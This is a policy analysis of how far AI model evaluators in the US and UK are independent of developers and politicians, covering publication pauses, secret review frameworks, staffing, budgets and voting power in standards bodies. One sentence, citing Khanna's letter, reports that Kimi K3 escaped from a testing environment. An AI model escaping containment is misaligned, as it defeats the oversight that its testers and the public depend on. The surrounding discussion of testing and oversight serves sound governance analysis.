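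CAISI's choice of which results to publish favours American companies. The model evaluations NIST lists from CAISI since June 2025 are of Chinese models, and American models appear in them mainly as baselines. One, in September 2025, found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in announcing it that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

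Later findings followed the same pattern. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

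The measurements may well be sound. CAISI credited Chinese developers with real progress, and the UK AISI put its name to the Kimi K3 results. But CAISI, which is part of a department that promotes American industry, has published the weaknesses of foreign competitors while keeping most of what it knows about American models private. This is partly because anyone can download and check an open-weight Chinese model, whereas CAISI sees unreleased American models under confidentiality. American developers still benefit from this imbalance, whether or not they asked for it.

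### The publication pause of 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

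Besides security, a contest between agencies may have motivated the pause. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. There is no sign that developers asked for the pause, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

Some publishing continued despite the pause. CAISI published the Kimi K3 results in July, and NIST also lists assessments of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, and GLM-5.3, which came out in August. In the autumn NIST added guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the draft guide on uplift. ABC News's statement in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

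It is harder to establish what the public lost. NIST lists no full evaluation of an American model since the joint tests with the UK AISI in late 2024, so it had mostly stopped publishing reports on American models long before June, when the pause made that practice an instruction.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that adversaries might steal American technology, but argued that open findings help other researchers build on CAISI's work and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

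On 13 August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. His letter was probably the congressional inquiry that ABC News later mentioned. His complaint was narrower than Budd's. He asked why CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Khanna (2026) added in the letter that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment in August, only weeks after CAISI's assessment. Even a complete answer about propaganda would not have given the public results for American models.

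### The unpublished White House framework

The White House completed its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it, although officials classified only the benchmarks and thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would be tested under the framework, had reviewed a draft.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House in September to ask for publication. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Consulting the largest developers made sense, since a voluntary scheme fails if they refuse to join. But nobody outside those meetings can tell whether the companies asked for better tests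 or easier ones, or what they obtained.

Through a freedom of information lawsuit, the campaign group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records in September, with nearly all of the substance blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the group's lead counsel called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that openness could prevent. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

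The security argument for keeping the test tasks secret is strong. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched vulnerabilities, and a developer that saw the tasks could train its model to fail them. The worry that developers would aim just below a published threshold is also reasonable.

Withholding the procedure is much harder to justify. Publishing how long a review lasts, who may see the results and how a company can dispute them would not show anyone how to attack a network. The government evidently did not consider the document dangerous enough to classify, and the developers best placed to exploit it had already seen a draft.

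### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists criticises the double role of the NSA's director, who both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. This double role could hide mistakes. Suppose the NSA's test uses a tool that doesn't work properly with a new model. The model scores below the threshold as a result, so officials never ask for early access to it. No outside expert sees the score, so only the people who made the mistake could notice it.

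The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build the benchmarks and set the threshold together, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), a law firm's summary. But the director makes the final decision on each model, and the Treasury and CISA are a limited check if they rely on the NSA's knowledge of attacks. By Budd's account, the director also decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore learn that its model is over the threshold without learning why.

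The NSA also has an interest unrelated to safety. It breaks into foreign computer networks as part of its intelligence work, so early access to a very capable hacking model could be useful to it. There is no evidence that this has affected a decision, but an outside reviewer would have reason to check.

Defenders of the arrangement can point out that few organisations understand state-level hacking as well as the NSA, and that every additional reviewer could leak the tests. Formally, the designation also leads only to a request for up to 30 days' early access. Many regulators, such as food safety agencies, both set limits and apply them, but a food company can read the limit, see the laboratory result and go to court. The NSA's double role would be much less troubling if the AI companies and some independent experts could do something similar, even in private.

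### What the findings led to

The government's most forceful responses in 2026 came from outside the evaluation scheme. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it (Bloomberg, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Both companies objected that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

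The companies may have been right. If a model could do little that its rivals couldn't, shutting off access to it would have done its users a lot of harm and protected few people. But both companies stood to lose sales, so they had an obvious reason to play down the danger. The public can't tell whether they were right, because the government has not released the findings behind either intervention or made clear whether CAISI's tests played any part.

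Published tests can at least narrow such a dispute. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" over matters such as government approval of models. Within days the joint assessment showed that the Chinese model was still well behind the best American ones at hacking. This suggested that American restraint had not yet erased the country's lead in the ability that worried officials most, though it didn't refute Sacks's wider point about commercial competition.

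Severe consequences also affect the earlier steps of an evaluation. A company that expects a bad result to cost it a month of sales has more reason to offer testers less time, argue for a higher threshold and contest the draft. But a test protects nobody if a bad result never has consequences. Clear rules about which findings lead to which response would reduce the incentive to resist, because a company could then cooperate without fearing an improvised ban.

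The companies' complaints about improvised decisions had an effect. By 20 July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards.

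## Staff, budgets and political control

A developer can influence an evaluation body without holding a seat in it. Many of the people who test models for governments used to work for a developer, and some will work for one later. The evaluation bodies' budgets and their directors' jobs also depend on politicians, whom developers lobby.

### Recruits from the tested companies

Few people outside the frontier developers know how to get the most out of a new model, so state evaluation bodies recruit from the companies they test. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend). Jade Leung, the UK AISI's chief technology officer and now its vice-chair, worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving joined the UK AISI as research director in 2024 from Google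 DeepMind, and had earlier worked at OpenAI.

People also move from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House aide and the American institute's first director, left in February 2025 (*US AI Safety Institute director leaves*, 2025) and later joined Anthropic. More such moves are likely. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. These recruits will need other jobs afterward, and developers are the obvious employers.

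Working at an AI developer makes people better testers, because someone who has trained models knows which internal records to ask for and can tell when a company's explanation of a strange result is implausible. It doesn't necessarily make them lenient, since people sometimes leave a developer because they think it is careless. The prospect of a future job at a developer may be a bigger problem than past employment. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI in a year has a reason to keep its managers happy, even if nobody there ever mentions a job.

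Conflict-of-interest rules deal better with past ties than with hopes of a future job, and none of the rules below covers a tester who writes a lenient report hoping for an offer that nobody has made. Section 208 of the US federal criminal code bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. It covers shares in a developer and any job the official is already negotiating. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. Former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific case they handled, but they may work for that company. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require some departing civil servants to get permission for outside jobs for up to two years.

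Strict rules also limit which staff a small office can assign to an evaluation. The American institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. If three of them had just left the same developer, a quarter of the office would have been barred from working on that developer's models, including the people who knew those models best. Enforcement may also be weak. One academic interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, said that government ethics offices review AI conflicts less rigorously than conflicts in older industries, because the offices often don't know the AI companies or the jobs in them.

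### Four days as director

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and had left by Thursday. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) reports that anonymous sources told The Washington Post that the White House had forced him out and that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. One source said that some senior White House figures had not known of the appointment in advance.

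Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a supply chain risk (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A Commerce Department official thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

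Burns's ties to Anthropic were probably the main reason for his removal, although no official has said so publicly. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same explanation, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it obvious. Transformer, however, attributes the decision only partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

The White House seems to have removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic, which had fallen out with the administration, rather than to enforce a conflict-of-interest rule. By Ball's account, Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the post, which removed the most direct conflict. None of these reports mentions an objection to his time at OpenAI, whose models CAISI also tests. An ethics office could still have had sound doubts about Burns, because a director who had to avoid Anthropic's models for a year would have missed some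 of CAISI's most important work. But it could have raised those doubts before he moved across the country for the job.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and made his career in government and universities. He resigned in July after about three months, and Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce Department official then told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the department's April statement had presented Fall simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that CAISI still had none.

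Fall's background outside the AI industry did not give his agency much influence. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's models shortly before the June export controls on them, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Because of the publication pause, the public learned CAISI's opinion from the company it had tested. Anthropic may have reported it accurately, but outsiders could not check what else the testers had found.

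### What evaluators can afford

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Its parent agency, NIST, received $1.85 billion in total, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), so CAISI got about 0.5% of NIST's money.

The UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI. ABC News put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reported that the UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two ratios are roughly consistent because Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, including half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Both imply a UK AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

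Even that is far less than developers spend. In early 2024, an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues was already referring to "billion-dollar training runs". A billion dollars would cover CAISI's annual appropriation for a century, or the UK AISI's budget for about 12 years. Developers can also pay staff far more. The ordinary US federal pay scale ends just below $200,000 a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each ten times CAISI's annual budget, though Meta disputed his account.

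A lack of money can make an evaluator more dependent on the companies it tests. If an experienced tester costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's appropriation would pay for 33 testers and leave almost nothing for computing. An agency in that position needs the developer to provide free use of its model, and probably also engineers' time and some testing software. With more money, the agency could build its own practice networks, run more attempts at each task and check the developer's advice about elicitation.

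The published record is consistent with this, but only weakly. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Funding is one plausible explanation. CAISI may also have reported flaws that the companies did not list, and OpenAI had credited it with finding two vulnerabilities in 2025.

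Estimates of what CAISI needs are close to what Britain already spends. IFP, a Washington think tank, says CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to establish CAISI in law, puts the figure at about $100 million. His bill provides only $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow, and he withdrew an amendment that would have raised it to $100 million.

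### OpenAI's campaign for a bigger CAISI

OpenAI also wants CAISI to have more money. In June 2026 it asked Congress to increase funding for AI testing at the Commerce Department and to add scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Politico's *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026) reports that the company also proposed mandatory evaluations of advanced models, led by CAISI rather than the NSA. But OpenAI opposed any requirement for government approval before release.

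On a generous reading, OpenAI wants CAISI to have more money because it wants a competent examiner. A weak tester might miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and either could hurt the company. Mandatory evaluations would bind OpenAI as well as its rivals. Chris Lehane, one of its senior executives, said no single lab should make such decisions alone. People with no stake in OpenAI's sales also want more money for CAISI, including Kratsios and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee.

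Sceptics can reply that OpenAI was choosing its examiner. Lehane praised CAISI's existing relationship with the leading companies, which the NSA lacked. He also worried that classified benchmarks would make it hard for companies to know when a model had crossed the threshold for review. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* summed up OpenAI's pitch as a request for capacity to evaluate models without authority to block them. A well-funded testing office might also help the company argue that Congress need not create a licence.

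Both readings could be right. OpenAI may well want good tests that have no binding consequences, and its public position fits that description.

Taxpayers would provide the money, so CAISI would owe OpenAI nothing directly. But it might come to rely on the industry's support in Congress, which would give it a reason not to alienate the industry. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reports that when the office faced staff cuts in early 2025, it survived partly because of general support from the technology industry, along with pushback from Congress and the staff's technical expertise. It would be revealing to see whether OpenAI still asked for the money after CAISI published a finding that reduced its sales.

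### How outside experts saw industry influence in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about this kind of influence in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British civil society groups. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who was then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose models.

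They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry might influence policy, invited additions and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
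| Academic capture | Industry money and computing power shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts or admired executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence coverage through sponsorship and contacts | 7 |

Movement of staff between government and industry was not on this list, and the experts disagreed about it. Some saw no major problem yet. Others expected one once governments began to regulate AI, partly because there were so few credible experts without ties to industry or a wish to work there later. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

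None of them thought companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulatory institutions. That is the study's closest category to an industry seat. The plan for SAFA came later, so their answer may be out of date.

The study helps identify channels of influence that people might otherwise overlook, but it can't measure them. Fifteen interviews on agenda-setting show that informed outsiders worried about it, but not how often companies attempt it or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and the prepared table may have prompted some answers. The interviews were about American AI policy in general and covered legislation much more than model testing. The researchers deliberately left out ways industry influence might benefit the public, so their results can't show whether it does more harm than good. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a darker view in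 *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

### An informal line to the White House

In November 2026 ABC News carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former government officials. A month earlier President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

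Critics fear that the White House will soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. The White House also has its own reason to prefer good test results, because in September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and a bad result could suggest that the pact was failing. Defenders of the new arrangement reply that being close to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

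The defenders' argument has some merit. CAISI had little influence when it was further from the White House, and Kratsios, who works in the White House, supports a larger budget. Britain's experience offers some support too. The UK AISI has close ties to the centre of government, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, but the institute still published a report about Mythos 5 that embarrassed an American company. Publishing a finding that embarrassed British ministers would be a harder test of its independence.

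The critics can cite several examples of political control over CAISI, including Burns's removal and the pause in publication, but no known example of an altered finding. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department also removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, without explanation. An informal reporting line makes such control harder to trace, because it may leave no written instruction for Congress or a court to examine.

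Politicians can also give industry influence that it doesn't have with the testers. The June export controls resulted from a struggle among people the president listens to, and Transformer lists several business leaders among them.

In early 2025 Elon Musk had both kinds of power. He led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, while his company xAI had an agreement to work with the institute, more than a year before NIST announced one. The administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), and most of the institute's staff were probationary. The institute largely escaped the firings, and there is no evidence that Musk tried to influence a test. Still, its staff had to work with a developer whose owner was leading an effort that threatened their jobs.

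Making a testing body more independent of industry may therefore do nothing to make it more independent of politicians, and vice versa. Longer waiting periods between jobs would weaken testers' ties to developers, but they wouldn't stop a White House official from suppressing a report. A director whom the president could not easily dismiss might resist that official but still have to hire most of the staff from OpenAI and Google. Industry funding like that planned for SAFA would make a testing body less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies.

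Obernolte's bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026, mainly addresses the political problem. It would write CAISI's duties into law, making the agency harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce Department office or into its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to a different department, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

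## How votes are counted in standards committees

The state evaluation bodies give developers no vote, so evidence about how much influence a vote gives has to come from standards committees. Their voting rules differ a great deal. Some committees let a company vote in its own name, while others let only countries vote, so a company has to work through the people who decide a country's position.

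### Who votes, and how many votes a draft needs

Worldwide standards come mainly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. Europe has three official standards bodies: CEN, which covers most subjects, CENELEC, which covers electrical technology, and ETSI, which began with telecommunications. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits private organisations that write standards and sets conditions for their committees.

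The current rulebooks of ISO/IEC (2026), CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETSI (2026) and ANSI (2025) set these requirements for approving a draft:

| Body | Who votes | What a draft needs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Countries, one vote each | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN | Countries | 55% of votes, from countries with 65% of the population of all those voting |
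| CENELEC | Countries | A simple majority, and 71% of weighted votes |
| ETSI, for its own standards | Companies and other members, with larger companies' votes weighted by turnover | 71% of weighted votes |
| ANSI-accredited bodies | Committee members, grouped by interest | In ANSI's example, votes from most of the committee and approval by two-thirds of those voting |

According to ISO, a country joins one of its committees as either an observer or a participating member, and participating members must vote on the committee's drafts. Countries outside the committee may also vote, and their votes count towards the cap on negative votes. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments, so a country that wants to stop a draft must at least give a technical reason.

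The one-quarter cap on negative votes can matter more than the two-thirds rule. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. If ten vote against the draft, it has its two-thirds majority but fails because more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Eight votes against would also defeat it. If ten countries from outside the committee also voted in favour, ten negative votes would be exactly a quarter of the total and the draft would pass. A company that wants a standard approved can therefore benefit from finding support in countries that took no part in writing it.

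CEN and CENELEC have the same 34 member countries and give large countries' votes more weight. In CENELEC, Germany has 29 votes and Malta has three. The two bodies also have joint committees, including JTC 21, which writes the standards for the EU's AI Act. Each draft from a joint committee follows the voting rules of whichever body leads on it.

ETSI is unusual because companies are members in their own right. A company's number of votes depends on its worldwide turnover from electronic communications, ranging from four for turnover of up to €135 million to 29 for more than €8 billion. Universities, non-profit user associations and small firms get three votes each, so it takes ten of them to outvote one company with 29 votes. Such a company has as many votes as the government of a country with a GDP above €800 billion. Companies can't gain votes through subsidiaries, because ETSI counts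 only one weighted vote per corporate group. For documents with the status of European Standards, ETSI uses weighted national votes instead.

ANSI's main protection is a balance rule, which limits the share of seats that one interest group, such as producers, may hold. On safety committees, no group should hold more than a third of the seats, and on other committees no group should hold a majority. A consultant counts as part of whichever group pays for the work. Otherwise, producers could fill the seats meant for the general public with consultants they pay.

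The rule is fairly lenient. ANSI calls these limits historical criteria and can approve a different formula. If a committee lacks balance, the organisation that runs it must look for members from the missing groups, but work can continue in the meantime. No one has to check whether one group dominates the committee unless an affected party complains in writing. These terms remain in force, since ANSI (2026) asked accredited organisations to confirm this year that they comply with the 2025 edition.

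### Companies inside national delegations

Where only countries vote, each national standards body sets up a committee to decide the country's position. Companies, universities, public agencies and campaigners can join, often for a fee. The national delegation then presents the agreed position at the European or international meeting.

A company with offices in several countries can join several of these national committees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described this in *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Other insiders told the group that large companies hire consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that if he ran a large company, he would send his best people to Germany and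 France and repeat their arguments everywhere else.

CEN weights national votes by population. For standards that the European Commission has requested, it separately counts the votes of its 29 members from the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Germany, France and the Netherlands have about 37 per cent of the population in that count, so if those three voted against a draft and the other 26 voted for it, the draft would fall short of the required 65 per cent. A company could therefore obstruct a draft by persuading three national committees, even if the other 26 supported it.

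Nationality matters less while experts are drafting a standard. ISO drafts standards in working groups, which consist mainly of experts whom countries appoint but who act in a personal capacity. If Ireland appoints an employee of an American company, that employee need not defend an Irish position. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". ISO lets a committee limit the number of experts from each country, but this does little to restrict a company with one expert from each of seven countries.

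The group also found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. The rules require delegation heads to present the position their national committee has agreed, but delegation heads can still choose when to ask an awkward question and how warmly to support a proposal.

The investigation relied on little more than ten interviews, several of them anonymous, and its publisher had a strong view of the subject. It is good evidence that these tactics exist, but it can't show how often they change a country's vote. A company also has to win over each national committee, which may include its rivals. Still, a company with no formal vote at CEN can contribute to a dozen national positions there, while at ETSI it is limited to one vote.

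### Consensus and the power to keep objecting

Committees have to deal with most disagreements long before the final vote. ISO and the European bodies require consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as the absence of negative votes. The committee's chair normally judges whether consensus exists.

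ISO counts opposition as sustained only if it is expressed at minuted meetings and maintained by an important part of the interest concerned. A large company can send someone to every meeting for years, but a consumer group with a strong objection may have only one volunteer to make it. If that volunteer can't attend the next three meetings, the chair may reasonably conclude that the opposition has ended.

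The procedures that protect minorities also favor those who can stay involved longest. An ISO committee draft goes out for comment for eight to 16 weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment. If two participating members reject the proposed way forward, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. The cycle can then start again with a new draft. A company with full-time standards staff can easily keep up with repeated rounds, and a company that likes the existing situation benefits from every month without a standard, even if it never wins a vote.

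Under ISO's directives, sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The chair has to try to resolve it in good faith but may record the objection and move on. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of participating members can be enough. CEN and CENELEC also allow a majority vote when consensus fails, and they hold no more than two rounds of public comment on a draft. A determined objector can delay a text for a long time but probably can't stop it without allies.

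JTC 21 had a dispute of this kind over a standard for quality management, the procedures a company uses to ensure that its AI products comply with the law. Large technology companies wanted to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Others objected that it dealt with how an organisation runs itself, whereas the AI Act regulates products. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. The committee finally agreed to go through the international text line by line and keep what suited the Act.

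Some interviewees suspected the companies of delaying on purpose to keep the work at ISO, where industry is stronger. They may be right, but the companies' opponents held out for just as long, and they had a good case. The Commission itself said that the international standard dealt with risks to the organisation, not to people's health, safety and rights. The opponents' persistence protected the public interest here, but it delayed the work by a year.

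### The power of a four-vote bloc

Committee members can gain influence by voting together. Suppose a committee has 12 members and needs eight votes to approve a draft. Four members work for producers and always vote the same way, while the other eight decide independently. If those four oppose a draft, it fails unless all eight of the others support it.

The Banzhaf measure quantifies this advantage. It is the share of all possible combinations of the other votes in which a voter is decisive, meaning that changing that voter's vote alone would change the result. The bloc counts as a single voter.

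The eight independent members can vote in 2^8, or 256, different ways. The draft fails if fewer than four independent members support it and passes if all eight do, however the bloc votes. There are 70 ways for exactly four members to be in favour, 56 for five, 28 for six and eight for seven, so the bloc decides the result in 162 of the 256 combinations, or 63 per cent.

An independent member faces the bloc and seven other independents, which again gives 256 combinations. That member is decisive in the 35 combinations where the bloc and exactly three of the others are in favour, and in the one where the bloc is against and all seven others are in favour. These 36 combinations are 14 per cent of the total. If the four producers voted independently, each of the 12 members would be decisive whenever exactly seven of the other 11 were in favour, which happens in 330 of 2,048 combinations, or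 16 per cent.

The bloc thus has four times as many votes as an independent member and is four and a half times as likely to decide the result. But the measure assumes that every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, regardless of how the others vote. Drafts reach a ballot after months of negotiation, when most members are inclined to approve. If the bloc and each independent member had a 90 per cent chance of voting yes, the bloc would still be decisive 57 per cent of the time and an independent member only 5 per cent, making the bloc about 11 times as likely to decide the result.

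ANSI's balance rule allows producers at most four of 12 seats on a safety committee and six on other committees. Six producers voting together could defeat any draft on their own, and their votes would be decisive in 57 of the 64 possible combinations of the other members' votes, or 89 per cent. Each of the six remaining members would be decisive in five of 64, or 8 per cent.

A limit on seats also doesn't limit a group's share of the votes cast. Under ANSI's example of a voting rule, two-thirds of those voting must approve a draft. If one independent member of a committee of 12 abstains, the four producers can defeat a draft by themselves, because the other seven votes are less than two-thirds of 11. If only seven members vote, the minimum for a committee that size, the producers have a majority and need just one ally to pass a draft. When public-interest members can't afford to attend and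 don't vote remotely, they therefore increase the producers' share of the vote.

Another weakness of the measure is that it gives equal credit for passing a draft and for stopping one. If the committee needed nine votes instead of eight, the four producers would have an outright veto, yet their Banzhaf score would drop from 63 to 36 per cent, because most drafts would fail anyway under random voting. A company that mainly wants to avoid a strict test cares much more about stopping a draft, so its Banzhaf score may understate its power to do that.

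### Steel, plastic and 230 new members

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, a rival to the steel tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. The proposal still had to go to the association's annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it.

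Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit at its meeting, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. At the meeting, organisers directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, 164 of the 394 opposing votes came from other members.

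The steel companies may have had a point about safety, since there was scientific reason to fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But none of their recruits made that argument at the meeting, and few had the technical papers needed to follow the debate.

Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board concluded that the steel group had gotten around the rules without breaking them, and let the vote stand. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied Tube argued that the code was in effect legislation, and that antitrust law protects companies that lobby for legislation.

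The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). It noted that the association was a private body whose members included companies with money at stake. Those companies could argue their case there with accurate evidence, or lobby governments directly, but they risked antitrust liability if they stacked the association with voters who shared their interest in keeping out a competitor. In dissent, Justice Byron White worried that the threat of lawsuits would drive away the manufacturers whose knowledge made such codes useful.

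The association allowed plastic conduit in low buildings in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987. It later required members to have belonged for 180 days before they could vote at the technical meeting, which prevents last-minute recruitment but not recruitment planned further ahead. The ruling would probably also cover a private body in which rival AI developers voted on tests. But it most helps competitors that have lost sales, and a member of the public affected by a weak test would find it much harder to prove such a loss.

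### The vote on Microsoft's document format

Microsoft Office saves documents in a format called Office Open XML, or OOXML. By 2007 some governments wanted to use only open-standard formats, and ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument. Microsoft therefore had a strong commercial reason to want ISO approval too. Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted OOXML to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure that gave countries five months to consider more than 6,000 pages.

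In Sweden, about 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the national committee shortly before it decided the country's vote. The committee voted in favour. It then emerged that a Microsoft employee had sent partners a message offering marketing support in connection with joining and voting yes. Microsoft acknowledged the message and called it an individual's mistake.

The Swedish standards institute annulled the ballot because, it said, one participant had voted more than once. The new members and the offer were not the reason. There was no time for a new ballot before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained. As with the steel companies' recruits, the organisation's rules did not prohibit bringing in a crowd of new voters.

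OOXML failed its international vote in September 2007. Of the 32 participating members that voted yes or no, 17 (53 per cent) were in favour, short of the required two-thirds. Of all 69 countries that voted yes or no, 18 (26 per cent) were against, just over the 25 per cent cap. If Sweden had voted yes, 55 per cent of participating members would have been in favour and slightly under 26 per cent of all countries against, so OOXML would still have failed both tests.

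Packing one national committee was therefore not enough. The list of voters also drew suspicion, because about 11 countries had become participating members in the run-up to the ballot and most of them voted yes. They were entitled to join, and some may have wanted a say on a format their governments used every day. Microsoft's opponents, including IBM, also lobbied national committees hard.

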